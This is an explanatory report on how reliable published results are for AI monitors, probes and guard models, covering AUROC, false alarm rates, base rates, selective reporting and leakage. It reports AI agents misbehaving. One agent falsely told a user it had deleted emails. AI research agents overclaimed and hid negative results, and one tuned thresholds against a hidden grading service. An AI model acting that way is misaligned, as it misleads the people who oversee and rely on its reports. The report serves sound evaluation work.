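# How far safety decisions can rely on published results for AI detectors and monitors

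## What a detector result measures and what a safety decision needs

An AI detector is a method that scores an AI system's inputs, outputs or internal activity for signs of a specified problem. Examples include a lie, a request for help with a cyberattack, or an agent (an AI system that carries out tasks with software tools) deleting files that nobody asked it to delete. A detector is called a monitor when it runs on a system in use and its flags lead to blocking or human review. Large AI developers now routinely run monitors. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a November 2026 account of the company's safeguards, lists monitoring alongside model alignment (training a model to behave as intended), sandboxing (confining it to a sealed-off computer environment) and blocking.

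Developers and regulators choose safeguards partly based on figures that researchers and companies publish for how well detectors work. To produce these figures, testers collect examples of the problem and harmless examples, run the detector on both, and count the flags. How far a safety decision can rely on these counts depends on what went into them and on the decision itself.

### What each kind of detector reads

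A text monitor is usually a general-purpose language model instructed to look for problems. It reads the transcript, which includes the conversation, an agent's commands, their results and sometimes the agent's written reasoning. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, which documents a service for outside developers, describes a monitor that reviews an agent's reasoning and actions and can stop the conversation.

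Guard models are classifiers, often small language models with extra training, that label a prompt or an answer as safe or harmful. Meta's Llama Guard is a well-known example. A guard model typically reads the text of a single exchange rather than a long record of actions.

A probe is a small classifier trained on a language model's activations rather than on text. Activations are the long lists of numbers that each layer of the model produces for every word or piece of a word in a passage. In the simplest design, the probe multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results. The model computes its activations anyway, so running a probe takes almost no extra computation. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study of probes for cyberattack requests, reports probes that matched the performance of language-model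 classifiers at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost.

Developers often use these designs in sequence. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a sequence that starts with probes, followed by a model that reviews transcripts, automated investigation, and finally people. Kramár and colleagues tested a shorter sequence, in which a language model judged only the cases where the probe's result was uncertain. The language model reviewed fewer than a tenth of the prompts, and together they missed fewer attacks than the language model alone. A published result for one detector may therefore describe a component that nobody would use by itself.

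### Detection rate, false alarm rate, threshold and AUROC

Some text monitors answer yes or no outright. Most other detectors produce a score, and somebody has to pick the threshold, the score at which the detector raises a flag. Suppose that a test uses 100 bad transcripts and 1,000 harmless ones, and that the scores fall into three bands. (The numbers are invented.)

| Score | Bad transcripts | Harmless transcripts |
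|---|---|---|
| High | 60 | 10 |
| Middle | 30 | 90 |
| Low | 10 | 900 |
| Total | 100 | 1,000 |

With the threshold at "high", the detector flags 60 of the 100 bad transcripts, a detection rate (also called recall or true positive rate) of 60%. It also flags 10 of the 1,000 harmless ones, a false alarm rate (or false positive rate) of 1%. Lowering the threshold to "middle" raises the detection rate to 90%, but also raises the false alarm rate to 10%. The same detector produces both results, so a detection rate means very little without its false alarm rate.

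AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", doesn't require choosing a threshold. It is the probability that a random bad case scores higher than a random harmless one, with ties counting as half. Random scoring gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The table's 100 bad and 1,000 harmless transcripts form 100,000 such pairs. The 60 bad transcripts in the high band each outscore 990 harmless ones and tie with 10, which gives 60 × 995 = 59,700. The 30 in the middle band add 30 × 945 = 28,350, and the 10 in the low band add 10 × 450 = 4,500. Dividing the total of 92,550 by 100,000 gives an AUROC of about 0.93.

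Researchers set thresholds in different ways. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, chose theirs so that at most 1% of a reserved set of harmless prompts would reach it. Kramár and colleagues instead minimised a weighted sum of errors, in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counted 50, a missed attack 5, and a false alarm on a harmless cybersecurity question 2. They chose these weights mainly because they wanted almost never to flag an ordinary user. The overall error figure depends on these weights, so an operator who fears missed attacks more would rank the same detectors differently.

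The false alarm rate also depends heavily on which harmless cases the testers used. In the Google DeepMind tests, the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as a classifier, flagged 0.3% of ordinary short prompts and 14% of harmless questions about cybersecurity. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) reports a wider gap for probes that detect prompt injection, meaning instructions planted in material that an agent reads. A probe with standard training flagged a median 80% of the harmless counterparts of attack cases and 98% of harmless look-alikes. Training on better-matched harmless examples cut those rates to 17% and 11%.

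Sometimes the first test of a detector uses the wrong harmless cases. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) concerns a detector for tampering with an agent's stored notes. The paper's first version measured the false alarm rate on sessions in which somebody had tampered with the notes but the agent had leaked nothing. In a follow-up test on 4,160 sessions of ordinary harmless use across 13 models, the false alarm rate was 41.2%.

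### How a high AUROC can go with a weak detector

AUROC gives equal weight to every pair of one bad and one harmless transcript, but an operator who can tolerate few false alarms can flag only the highest-scoring transcripts. A detector that scores 2% of harmless transcripts above every bad one and the other 98% below every bad one has a high AUROC of 0.98. Yet at a false alarm rate of 1% it catches no bad transcripts, because the threshold for that rate is higher than any bad transcript's score.

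A published result from *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) comes close to this. The paper's benchmark has 477 everyday office and shopping tasks in simulated applications, each with some pressure on the agent to misreport what it had done. One agent ran out of its query allowance, deleted no emails and told the user that it had deleted all the eligible ones. A language model judge compared the agents' reports with the record of their actions and labelled the misleading ones, though deception is hard to label (see "Whether the test cases represent real failures"). The researchers then replayed the trajectories, the full records of each agent's run, through a second, openly available model and trained probes on that model's activations.

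For falsification, meaning an outright false claim, the test had 37 deceptive trajectories and 295 others. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.979. It caught 7 of the 37 deceptive trajectories (18.9%) at a 1% false alarm rate, 21 (56.8%) at 2%, and all 37 at 5%. A second detector, which also covered concealment and evasive wording, had an AUROC of 0.943 and caught 35.9% at a 2% false alarm rate. Zhang and colleagues report all these numbers and warn that a high AUROC does not guarantee sensitivity at strict false alarm limits, but a safety document that quoted only the 0.979 would omit that warning.

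The sample is also small. With 21 catches out of 37, a standard 95% interval for the detection rate runs from about 41% to 71%.

The researchers counted detections per trajectory but set their false alarm rates per turn, which is one step of the agent's run. If each harmless turn has a 2% chance of being flagged and the turns are independent, a harmless trajectory of 20 turns has a 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%, chance of at least one flag. An operator who read "2%" as the share of harmless runs needing review could underestimate that share by a factor of sixteen.

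Real turns are not independent, and the AUROC suggests that the true rate was much lower. At the 2% setting, 43.2% of the deceptive trajectories scored below the threshold. Every harmless trajectory above the threshold outranks all of those, so if a share *f* of harmless trajectories is above it, the AUROC falls by at least 0.432 × *f*. The AUROC was only 0.021 below a perfect score. If it describes whole trajectories, as the counts of 37 and 295 indicate, then *f* was at most about 5%. That upper limit is still more than double the stated rate, and readers should not have to work out the rate for whole trajectories themselves.

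AUROC can also stay almost unchanged while a deployed detector's error rates get worse. Shire and Kim trained probes to recognise harmful prompts, fixed the thresholds, and then replaced the underlying language model with a later release or training stage, as eventually happens in any deployed system. Even before the replacement, one probe with an AUROC of 0.917 caught only 39.6% of harmful prompts at the threshold set for a 1% false alarm rate. After the replacement, the false alarm rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12% in the worst of 18 comparisons. In another, the detection rate fell from 73.8% to 36.5% when Mistral-7B-Instruct was updated from version 0.1 to version 0.2. AUROC moved by no more than 0.0058 in any of the 18. AUROC depends only on how the scores are ranked, so if every score shifts by the same amount, it stays the same even though the threshold is now in the wrong place. Resetting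 the threshold using stored harmless prompts brought the false alarm rate back to its target in all nine comparisons of the study's first phase, so an operator who checks error rates at the threshold can correct this failure easily.

### Rare problems and the share of flags that are real

Suppose a company monitors one million transcripts, of which 100 are bad. The base rate, the share of transcripts that are bad, is 0.01%. The company's detector has a detection rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 1%, which would be a strong result in most published tests.

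It flags 90 of the 100 bad transcripts. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 harmless ones, which is 9,999. Reviewers face 10,089 flags, and about one in 112 is real. In general, for a base rate *b*, a detection rate *d* and a false alarm rate *f*, the real share of flags is

*bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

When problems are rare, this fraction depends mostly on the false alarm rate. For half the flags to be real, the company would need a false alarm rate of about 0.009%, or one false alarm per 11,000 harmless transcripts. Few published tests are large enough to establish a rate that low. If a detector raises no false alarms on *n* independent harmless cases, a tester can conclude with 95% confidence only that its false alarm rate is below roughly 3/*n*. With 295 harmless cases, that bound is about 1%. Lowering it to 0.009% would take about 33,000 harmless transcripts with no false alarms.

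The same arithmetic applies to detectors of AI-written text. *Policy-Conditioned AI-Use Detection* (Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia, 2026) considers a conference with 20,000 submissions and a detector that catches 80% of rule-breakers at a 1% false alarm rate. If 5% of authors broke the rules, the detector flags 800 rule-breakers and 190 innocent authors. If 1% did, it flags 160 rule-breakers and 198 innocent authors, so most of the flagged authors are innocent even though the detector's AUROC is the same in both cases.

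Detectors can still help find rare problems. One in 112 flagged transcripts is a real case, compared with one in 10,000 transcripts overall, and a second, more careful check can go through 10,089 flags but could never go through a million transcripts. Because real cases are so rare, though, a flag can't be treated as a confirmed case. OpenAI tells developers that a flag means only that an agent's actions need review. Checking the flagged transcripts, however carefully, also can't recover the 10 bad transcripts that the detector missed.

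An operator can estimate the false alarm rate from live traffic. Almost all of the traffic is harmless, so the share of transcripts flagged is very nearly the false alarm rate. The detection rate is much harder to estimate because it barely affects the number of flags. If the company's detector caught 45% of bad transcripts instead of 90%, flags would drop from 10,089 to 10,044, too small a change for anyone to notice. Reading unflagged transcripts at random barely helps either. An auditor who read 10,000 of them would have about a one-in-ten chance of finding any of the 10 bad transcripts the detector missed. OpenAI has acknowledged this problem for its own monitoring of AI agents. SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that the company could not yet confidently measure how much misbehaviour its monitor missed in open-ended real traffic.

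Decision-makers rely on tests with staged or collected cases for detection rates because they have little other evidence. Overstated rates in published tests matter so much because everyday operation will not correct them.

### Three decisions that need different evidence

Some decisions can tolerate much more overstatement in published results than others can. Suppose a developer's agents attempt 100 harmful actions over some period, and the people who must currently approve risky actions stop 80 of them. A detector becomes available with a published detection rate of 90%. Its rate on the developer's own traffic would be 60%, but nobody knows this.

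**Adding the detector to existing safeguards.** Twenty harmful actions currently get through. If the detector's misses are unrelated to the human ones, adding it would leave 2 at the published detection rate and 8 at the real one. The developer is better off either way. Even if the detector missed exactly the actions that people miss, the developer would lose only the running costs and the time spent on false flags. Weak evidence of detection is therefore often enough for this decision, provided that the false alarm rate is bearable, and the developer can measure that rate on its own traffic within days. The evidence needed also depends on what happens after a flag. Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia argue that a loosely calibrated screen may be good enough when a flag only decides what people read first, but that a flag that can trigger a sanction needs a stated error rate and the assumptions behind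 it.

When a developer is choosing between two detectors, only the difference in their performance matters. Published figures that overstate both by the same amount still rank them correctly, but uneven overstatement can reverse the ranking. For example, a detector with a published detection rate of 90% and a true rate of 80% is worse than one whose published and true rates are both 85%. The developer therefore needs results for both detectors on the same cases, at the same false alarm rate, and the cases should resemble its own. In tests by Kramár and colleagues, their selected probe missed 3% of attacks in very long prompts, while Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 6%. On attacks spread over several turns of conversation, the probe missed 26% and Gemini missed 14%, so neither is better in general. Their three best probe designs performed so similarly that retraining from different random starting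 points could have changed their ranking.

**Relaxing another safeguard because the detector exists.** Suppose the developer drops human approval and relies on the detector alone. At the published detection rate, 10 harmful actions get through instead of 20, which looks like an improvement and also saves a lot of tedious work. At the real rate, 40 get through, twice as many as before. The break-even detection rate is 80%, so the developer needs to know whether the detector is above or below that in actual use. The developer can't learn this from a ranking of detectors or an AUROC.

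This decision also depends on how much of the traffic a monitor checks and whether somebody acts on its flags in time to prevent harm, which a detection rate does not measure. OpenAI states that its monitoring service does not cover requests made through one of its interfaces, and that an action may be complete before the monitor identifies a concern. If a detector checks 90% of the traffic, catches 90% of the bad actions in it and raises half of its flags in time, it prevents about 40% of the harm. OpenAI advises developers to keep other safeguards in place, including human approval for consequential actions.

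The third decision is the one where an inflated figure does real damage, and a company can make it without announcing it. Releasing a more capable model on the grounds that monitoring will catch misuse relaxes a safeguard, just as abolishing an approval step does.

### The argument for discounting published figures

The case for treating a published detection rate as too high can be put in four steps.

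1. Published figures are selected for being good. Researchers try many things, and the favourable results are likelier to reach print.
2. The comparisons and test sets behind the figures flatter the detectors. The rival method may be weak, and the test may be too easy or may overlap with the training data.
3. The test cases differ from real failures, in ways that tend to make them easier to detect.
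4. Therefore a detector's performance in use is probably lower than its published figure, by an amount that can be estimated.

Each premise can be contested. On the first, some researchers do publish poor results. The memory-tampering study reported that its own detector failed on ordinary use, and Shire and Kim list all 137 entries of a registry in which they recorded their analyses, including failed predictions. Picking the best of many attempts also doesn't necessarily inflate the reported score. Kramár and colleagues trained each probe from 100 random starting points and kept the best, but they chose it using one set of data and reported its score on another.

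The second premise holds for some tests and fails for others. Every test set in the Google DeepMind study was deliberately different from the training data, and the results were correspondingly unflattering. Comparing a new detector with a weak one exaggerates the improvement but does not change the new detector's measured detection rate, so the premise matters more for choosing between detectors than for deciding whether to relax a safeguard.

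Real failures may be cruder than staged ones. For example, a monitor that reads the log can easily catch an agent that reports deleting emails when the log shows no deletion. Operators can also tune a detector on their own traffic and combine it with others, and published tests of a single method don't measure any improvement from doing so.

One weak point in the conclusion is the phrase "by an amount that can be estimated". An estimate requires detectors that were measured twice, once for publication and again under conditions closer to use. The section "How to discount a published figure" covers how well such pairs of measurements can support an estimate. Without one, the argument gives the direction of the difference but not its size. That may be enough for a developer deciding whether to add a detector, but not for one who wants to drop human approval and has to know whether the true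 rate is above 80%.

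## Selective reporting and the rewards for publishing

Published figures can be selected for being good even if nobody cheats. This happens whenever many people run tests with some random error and are rewarded for high scores.

### What researchers and companies gain from good results

Machine learning researchers publish mainly at conferences, and their careers depend on publishing there. *Reproducibility in Machine Learning-based Research* (Semmelrock, Ross-Hellauer and colleagues, 2024) describes a "publish or perish" culture that pushes researchers to place as many papers as they can at the highest-ranked venues. Computer science conferences are graded from A* down to C.

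NeurIPS, one of the largest of these conferences, asks reviewers to judge whether a paper is sound, clear, significant and original. Its guidelines (NeurIPS, 2026) do not explicitly require record scores, and they say that new insight into existing methods can be as valuable as a new method. But significance is harder to judge than a score. Karl, Kemeter and colleagues (2024), in *Position: Embracing Negative Results in Machine Learning*, argue that reviewers therefore use performance as a proxy for a paper's worth, and that researchers respond by avoiding projects likely to end in a negative result. This is their judgement rather than a measured result, and they acknowledge that reviewers have rejected some of their own papers for uncompetitive results.

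Suppose a researcher trains a probe to detect lies and gets an AUROC of 0.71. That looks low, so she checks her code, finds a bug, fixes it and gets 0.84. If a different bug had made the first run give 0.84, she probably wouldn't have checked. Similarly, Buchka, Hapfelmeier and colleagues (2021), in *On the optimistic performance evaluation of newly introduced bioinformatic methods*, describe how researchers look for errors when their own method does badly but find a bad result for a rival method plausible. Each step is reasonable, but the errors that survive mostly inflate the researcher's own results. Her next probe reaches only 0.62 after all the debugging she can think of. Writing it up would take months and reviewers would probably reject it, so she doesn't publish it.

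Companies have reasons of their own. *On closed-door AI safety research*, a forum post about why laboratories might keep safety findings to themselves, points out that announcing an unsolved problem looks bad. A company may also prefer not to publish a technique that works but costs too much to use, because critics would ask why it isn't using it. The post is an argument about motives and documents no suppressed papers. (The section "What developers and regulators ask of monitor evidence" takes up evidence that companies withhold.)

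### Unpublished studies, missing tests and tuning on the test set

Publication bias occurs when whole studies go unpublished because their results were not good. If six teams test lie-detecting probes and only the two with good results write them up, both papers may be accurate and complete. Together, though, they make the probes look better than all six results would, and nobody can discover this by reading either paper.

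Outcome reporting bias occurs when a published study leaves out some of its unfavourable results. A team might test its detector on eight datasets and report five, or report the AUROC instead of the detection rate at a 1% false alarm rate because that rate was poor. A careful reader can sometimes catch this, for instance when a well-known benchmark has eight parts and the results table has five. It is easier to catch if the team filed a public plan before starting, a practice called preregistration, but Karl and colleagues report that this has not caught on in machine learning.

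Undisclosed tuning on test data is harder to spot. Detector builders make many choices, such as which layer of the model a probe reads, how to word a monitor's instructions and where to set the threshold. They should make these choices on one set of cases and measure the result on another. *Ten ways to fool the masses with machine learning* (Minhas, Asif and Ben-Hur, 2019) lists failing to do this among the standard ways to get an overly optimistic score. A team that tunes on its test set may report all its final results accurately and still overstate how well the detector will do on new cases.

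A developer that tests one detector on fresh cases of its own gets a figure that none of these practices has inflated, even if they inflated the published one. The test will not show how many similar detectors failed and went unreported, which only a register of planned studies could reveal.

### How much picking the best adds

Suppose a team builds 20 variants of a detector, all with a true AUROC of 0.80. Each measured AUROC is 0.80 plus a normally distributed random error with a standard deviation of 0.02. The team reports the highest score.

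For *N* independent draws from a standard normal distribution, the expected value of the largest is

*m*(*N*) = ∫ *x* · *N* · φ(*x*) · Φ(*x*)^(*N*−1) d*x*,

where φ is the bell curve and Φ(*x*) is the chance that a draw falls below *x*. The formula adds up every way in which one of the *N* draws can land at *x* while the other *N* − 1 land below it. For 20 draws, *m* is about 1.87. The expected best score is therefore 0.80 + 1.87 × 0.02, or about 0.837. All 20 variants are equally good, so the extra 0.037 is pure luck.

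The gain from luck grows slowly with the number of variants tried. The best of 5 would score about 0.823, the best of 100 about 0.850 and the best of 1,000 about 0.865.

Independent errors are unrealistic, though, because a team normally tests all its variants on the same cases. If the test set happens to contain unusually obvious lies, every variant scores well. To allow for this, split each error into a part that all variants share and a part specific to one variant. If the correlation between the errors is ρ, the specific part has a standard deviation of σ√(1 − ρ), where σ is that of the whole error. The shared part moves all the scores together, so it has no effect on which variant wins and averages out to zero over many possible test sets. The expected excess is then

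σ · √(1 − ρ) · *m*(*N*).

With ρ = 0.75 the square root is one half, and the excess falls from 0.037 to about 0.019. The shared error can still make all the results too high or too low, but it doesn't raise them on average unless the team also picks among test sets.

Real variants also differ in quality, so picking the highest score tends to pick a better detector. Suppose that the true AUROCs have a mean of 0.80 and a standard deviation of 0.02, and that the measurement errors are independent and have the same standard deviation. The winner's expected score is then about 0.853, and its expected true AUROC is about 0.826. About half of its apparent advantage over the average variant is due to measurement error.

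Test set size matters more than any of this. The table is based on a standard formula for the random error of an AUROC, with a true value of 0.80 and equal numbers of bad and harmless cases.

| Bad cases (and as many harmless) | Standard deviation of the error | Excess of best of 20, independent errors | Excess of best of 20, correlation 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.063 | 0.118 | 0.059 |
| 250 | 0.020 | 0.037 | 0.018 |
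| 2,500 | 0.006 | 0.012 | 0.006 |

The excess shrinks with the square root of the number of cases, so a test ten times as large cuts it by about two thirds. Collecting thousands of harmless cases doesn't help much if there are only a few dozen bad ones. With 40 bad cases and 300 harmless ones, roughly the numbers in the AgentDecept test for false claims, the standard deviation is still about 0.043.

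Picking the best variant inflates detection rates in the same way, and only the bad cases in the test count towards a detection rate. In the earlier example of a developer thinking of dropping human approval, the break-even detection rate was 80%. Suppose a team tries 20 variants that all have a true detection rate of exactly 80%, on a test with 40 bad cases, and the variants' scores have a correlation of 0.75. The best variant would score about 86% on average, so the developer would see a comfortable margin that doesn't exist. With 1,000 bad cases, the best would score about 81%.

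A team can avoid the problem by choosing the best-scoring variant on one set of cases and reporting its score on another, as the Google DeepMind researchers did with their probes. The luck that raised the variant's score on the first set does not carry over to the second.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes how Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks language models by users' votes, let a few companies test several private versions of a model and report only the score of the version they preferred. Meta, Google and Amazon benefited most. In the study's simulation, testing 10 versions raised the best score by about 100 points. The researchers also entered private variants on the live site and found that submitting several can help even when the models are identical or nearly so.

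The same thing can happen across a whole field even if no team picks among variants. Suppose 100 teams each test one detector once, with a true AUROC of 0.80 and an error of 0.02 as before, and each team publishes only if it gets more than 0.82. About 16 papers appear, with an average AUROC of 0.83. The 16 teams worked independently and agree closely, but their figure is too high. Agreement between published papers is therefore weak evidence that a figure is right when only high results were published.

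### Evidence from other fields

*Unraveling overoptimism and publication bias in ML-driven science* (Saidi, Dasarathy and Berisha, 2024) starts from the observation that, among published studies that diagnosed brain disorders with machine learning, the larger ones reported lower accuracy. This is odd because classifiers should do better, or at least no worse, when they have more data to learn from.

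Saidi and colleagues model true accuracy as rising with sample size *n* towards a ceiling *A*, along the curve *A* + α*n*^β, with α and β both negative. They then add an error whose average is above zero, to represent tuning on the test set. Its average and spread both shrink as 1/√*n*. In the model, a team publishes only if the resulting accuracy passes a threshold, which is lower for larger studies. Small studies therefore have the most inflated figures. Saidi and colleagues used this model to estimate the true curve from published accuracies. In simulations, where they knew the true curve, their estimates were close to it.

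They then applied the method to real studies and compared the corrected ceilings with large studies published after the surveys they used.

| Diagnosis from brain scans | Corrected ceiling (95% interval) | Accuracy in a later large study | Sample size of that study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's disease | 88% (84–96%) | 91% | 85,721 |
| Schizophrenia | 73% (70–81%) | 80% | 1,100 |
| Autism | 87% (80–93%) | 75% | 1,026 |

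Two of the three later results fall inside the interval. The autism result is well below it, and Saidi and colleagues suggest that the large study's classifier could still improve. They may be right, but the same explanation could be given for any low result. The best estimates were off by 3, 7 and 12 percentage points, not all in the same direction. Those errors are too large for a developer to determine from the estimates whether a detector is above or below a break-even rate.

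The study also assumes both biases and shows that they could produce the pattern, but it doesn't show that anyone left out a result. Larger studies may instead include more varied patients, who are harder to classify, and the model has no term for that. The pattern is still a useful warning sign. If the figures for some type of detector fall as the tests get larger, the small tests probably overstate how well it works.

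White, Parsons and colleagues (2023) studied AUROC more directly in *Evidence of questionable research practices in clinical prediction models*, extracting 306,888 values from the abstracts of medical papers. They counted the values in steps of 0.01, compared the counts with a smooth curve, and found too many values just above 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 and too few just below. Medical researchers commonly label values above these cut-offs with words such as "acceptable" and "excellent", although the cut-offs have no scientific basis.

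This bump is hard to explain innocently. It also appears in *PLOS ONE*, a journal that welcomes negative results, so journals' rejections can't be the whole explanation. Some authors must be reanalysing their data or choosing what to report before they submit. The counts show that the practice is common, but not how far a typical figure is off, because nudging a result from 0.79 to 0.81 is enough to create such a bump. Research on AI detectors might not show the bump even if the practice were just as common, because the target there is usually the previous best score, which differs between benchmarks.

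Buchka and colleagues measured how the favourable treatment of new methods affects comparisons. They looked at software for cleaning up a type of genetic data and found 19 pairs of methods that the newer method's inventors had compared and that researchers with no stake in either later compared again. The inventors ranked their own method higher in 18 of the 19 pairs (94.7%). In the later comparisons, the newer method won 64.3% of the time. Newer methods therefore tended to be better, but much less reliably than their inventors' papers suggested. Buchka and colleagues call the study illustrative. They did not search systematically for papers, and the person who extracted the results knew which were which. The review of machine learning for fluid equations discussed in "Weak baselines" also found signs of reporting bias.

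Some psychology journals accept registered reports, deciding whether to publish a study based on its question and methods before anyone has the results. According to *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026), 96% of ordinary papers had positive results, compared with 44% of registered reports. The gap is very large, though part of it may arise because researchers choose registered reports for riskier ideas.

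Bell and Kampman (2021), in *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis*, describe a survey of more than 2,000 psychologists in which 67% admitted to selective reporting and 54% to presenting a hypothesis formed after seeing the results as one they had held from the start. These figures don't transfer to machine learning, which has stronger habits of sharing code and data and uses common benchmarks. Bell and Kampman remarked that the same survey could easily be run in machine learning, but nobody appears to have done so. In the nearest equivalent, *Diagnostic Foundation for Evaluating LLMs' Research Integrity as Co-Scientists* (2026), researchers asked 47 volunteers in AI, physics and medicine to describe questionable practices they had seen or suspected. The answers helped build a benchmark but don't show how common the practices are.

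### AI research agents overclaim too

AI agents can now carry out a study from idea to finished paper. In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave 100 research tasks from seven scientific fields to eight combinations of language model and agent software. For each of the 800 runs, a separate AI judge compared the agent's report with its code, logs and data. The judge found that the agent had both overclaimed and concealed negative results in 78.1% of the runs. In 82.5%, the agent identified a serious flaw while reviewing its own work but did not change its conclusion.

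One agent compared two detectors that find objects in images. The usual measure, mean average precision, runs from 0 to 1, and Fei and colleagues put a usable detector well above 0.5. The standard detector scored 0.015 and the new one 0.150. Both had failed, but the agent reported a 9.8-fold improvement. It noted that the absolute values were low but argued that the relative comparison was the finding to trust. The new detector was also 50% larger and ran at less than half the speed, which the agent treated as minor caveats. The improvement is unimpressive once both scores are known, which is a good reason to distrust any improvement quoted without them.

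Another agent tuned its thresholds on the test set. Its task was to train classifiers on three datasets of network attacks, and a grading service held the hidden test cases. The agent wrote a program that sent one threshold after another to the service, 128 calls according to the log, and kept the ones that scored best. The classifiers themselves were legitimate, and the result passed the benchmark's validity check.

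The 78.1% figure depends on the judge's accuracy. On 50 runs that human experts had also labelled, the experts had found about 85% of the failures the judge reported, and the judge missed about 19% of the failures the experts found. Fei and colleagues don't give these rates separately for overclaiming. There is also no matching audit of human researchers with full access to their logs, so the figure can't show that agents are worse than people. It does show that overclaiming can occur without career incentives.

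Agents also make it easy to try many variants. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) warns that an automated system may see test scores repeatedly while choosing which results to write up, which would build best-of-many selection into the process. Readers also can't easily check the output. *Beyond fabrication* (2026), an audit of nine research agents, found that the unsupported numbers in their papers were mostly real values attached to the wrong experiment, metric or run. Checking only that a number appears somewhere in the agent's files would therefore miss most of these errors. A reviewer has to trace each number to the specific result it is supposed to describe.

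### Whether AI safety research has the same bias

None of this evidence comes from research on AI monitors, and there are reasons to think AI safety differs from the fields above. Many AI safety researchers are trying to find out whether safeguards fail. Anthropic has published a negative result on lie detectors (see "Whether the test cases represent real failures"), and the memory-tampering study mentioned earlier reported its own detector's high false alarm rate.

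Conferences have also made some room for negative results. In 2026, researchers submitting to the main track of NeurIPS could label a paper "Negative Results". NeurIPS (2026) lists *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* as a model for this category. That 2016 paper showed that the usual explanations of why neural networks work on new data were inadequate, and it became one of the best known in the field. But the reviewing guidelines require a negative result to be surprising and to change how people approach an important question. They exclude papers that report only that an experiment did not turn out as hoped, so a paper reporting that a new probe is mediocre would not qualify.

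Karl and colleagues judge that negative results about a method other people already use are published more often than negative results about a researcher's own new method. A paper showing that a popular detector breaks down has a ready audience, while hardly anybody wants to read about an unknown detector that doesn't work.

Critics therefore may be tempted to report their worst result, much as inventors are tempted to report their best. Suppose a critic tries a detector with a true AUROC of 0.80 on 20 equally hard test sets, again with independent errors of 0.02, and reports the lowest score. The expected score is 0.763, as far below the true value as the inventor's best-of-20 was above it. In practice the gap could be larger, because test sets differ in difficulty and a critic can look for the hard ones. Finding a type of case on which a detector fails is valuable, but the score on those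 cases is a poor estimate of its performance on ordinary traffic.

Nobody appears to have measured publication bias in AI safety research. *Reproducibility* (2025), a paper on AI governance, states that researchers seldom publish negative results in AI, but gives no count. Chauhan, in *Dead Science Walking*, estimates the gap between published and true success rates at about 0.60 in drug discovery and 0.56 in psychology, but does not cover AI safety. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) examined 1,178 safety and reliability papers from large AI companies and leading universities, and found that company research increasingly concentrates on work done before a model's release. This finding concerns the subjects researchers choose, not whether unfavourable results go unpublished. *Quick thoughts on a database for pre-registering empirical AI safety experiments* proposes a register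 of planned studies, linked to a journal that would publish them whatever they found, which would make it possible to count the missing studies.

If the bias in a published figure hasn't been measured, its direction has to be judged from who produced the figure. Upward and downward biases don't cancel out for a particular detector, because they arise in different papers. A detector that has been in use for years has probably attracted critics, and a developer can compare their results with the inventors'. A new detector usually has only one paper, written by the people who built it, and the only selection of results so far has been in its favour.

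## What repeat tests of published results have found

When outsiders repeat a test, their result doesn't depend on what the detector's developers chose to report. But researchers use "reproduced" for several different kinds of test, and a detector can pass one and fail another.

### Rerunning, rebuilding and testing on new data

In a rerun, someone runs the original code on the original data and compares the output with the paper. This catches copying errors and scores that the code never produced, but not a badly designed test, which produces the same misleading result every time.

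In an independent rebuild, someone reimplements the method from the paper's description. If the new version performs as well as the original, the result didn't depend on a bug or on a setting that the paper left out. A failed rebuild is harder to interpret, because the description may have been too vague. Semmelrock and colleagues count missing detail about models, training and evaluation measures among the main barriers to repeating machine learning studies.

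A new-data test runs the same detector on different cases. This comes closest to what a developer needs to know, but many papers leave it out. Semmelrock and colleagues report that only about 15% of biomedical papers that recommend a model for clinical use or for a different group of patients support the recommendation with such a test.

Detectors for deepfakes (images, video or sound made or altered with AI) can score far lower on material from the internet than on the test sets in their own papers. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) ran freely available detectors on both. AUROC values were close to 1 on the papers' test sets. On material that people had come across online in 2024, the best AUROC was 0.58, and many were close to 0.5, which is chance. The original papers had calculated their scores correctly, but the detectors had perhaps learned patterns that existed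 only in the academic datasets.

A successful rerun gives limited reassurance. In *SoK*, Rieder, Raschke and colleagues (2026) reviewed 59 studies of web tracker detectors, programs that spot website code that records what visitors do. They reran seven of the detectors and got accuracies between 0.8 percentage points below and 2.8 points above the published values. These were the detectors with working code and a released model or dataset, which most of the papers lacked. All seven reruns also used the original test sets, so they can't show how well the detectors work on today's web.

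### How leakage inflates a score

Leakage occurs when a model gets information in training that it would not have in use. A rerun reproduces the inflated score exactly.

Suppose researchers want to detect an illness from people's voices. They record 100 people, half of them ill, ten times each (the numbers are invented).

1. They shuffle the 1,000 recordings and put 800 in the training set and 200 in the test set.
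2. Nearly every speaker now appears in both. A typical test recording has about seven others by the same person in the training set.
3. The classifier can score well by learning to recognise voices and remembering which ones belonged to ill people. It need not learn anything about the illness.
4. In the test, it recognises the speaker in 90% of recordings and answers correctly. It guesses on the other 10% and gets half of them right, so its accuracy is 95%.
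5. In a clinic, every new patient is a stranger. The classifier guesses every time and is right half the time.

If a classifier recognises a share *r* of the test recordings, and so labels them correctly, and has an accuracy of *a* on people it has not seen before, its test score is *r* + (1 − *r*)*a*. With *r* at 0.9, a useless classifier (*a* = 0.5) scores 95% and a good one (*a* = 0.8) scores 98%. The leaky test shrinks a 30-point difference in accuracy to 3 points, so it barely separates a good classifier from a useless one.

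The researchers can fix this by dividing the people instead of the recordings, with 80 people in the training set and the other 20 in the test set. This also shows how small the test is, because its 200 recordings come from only 20 people. If each person's recordings are much alike, the result is hardly more precise than a test on 20 cases.

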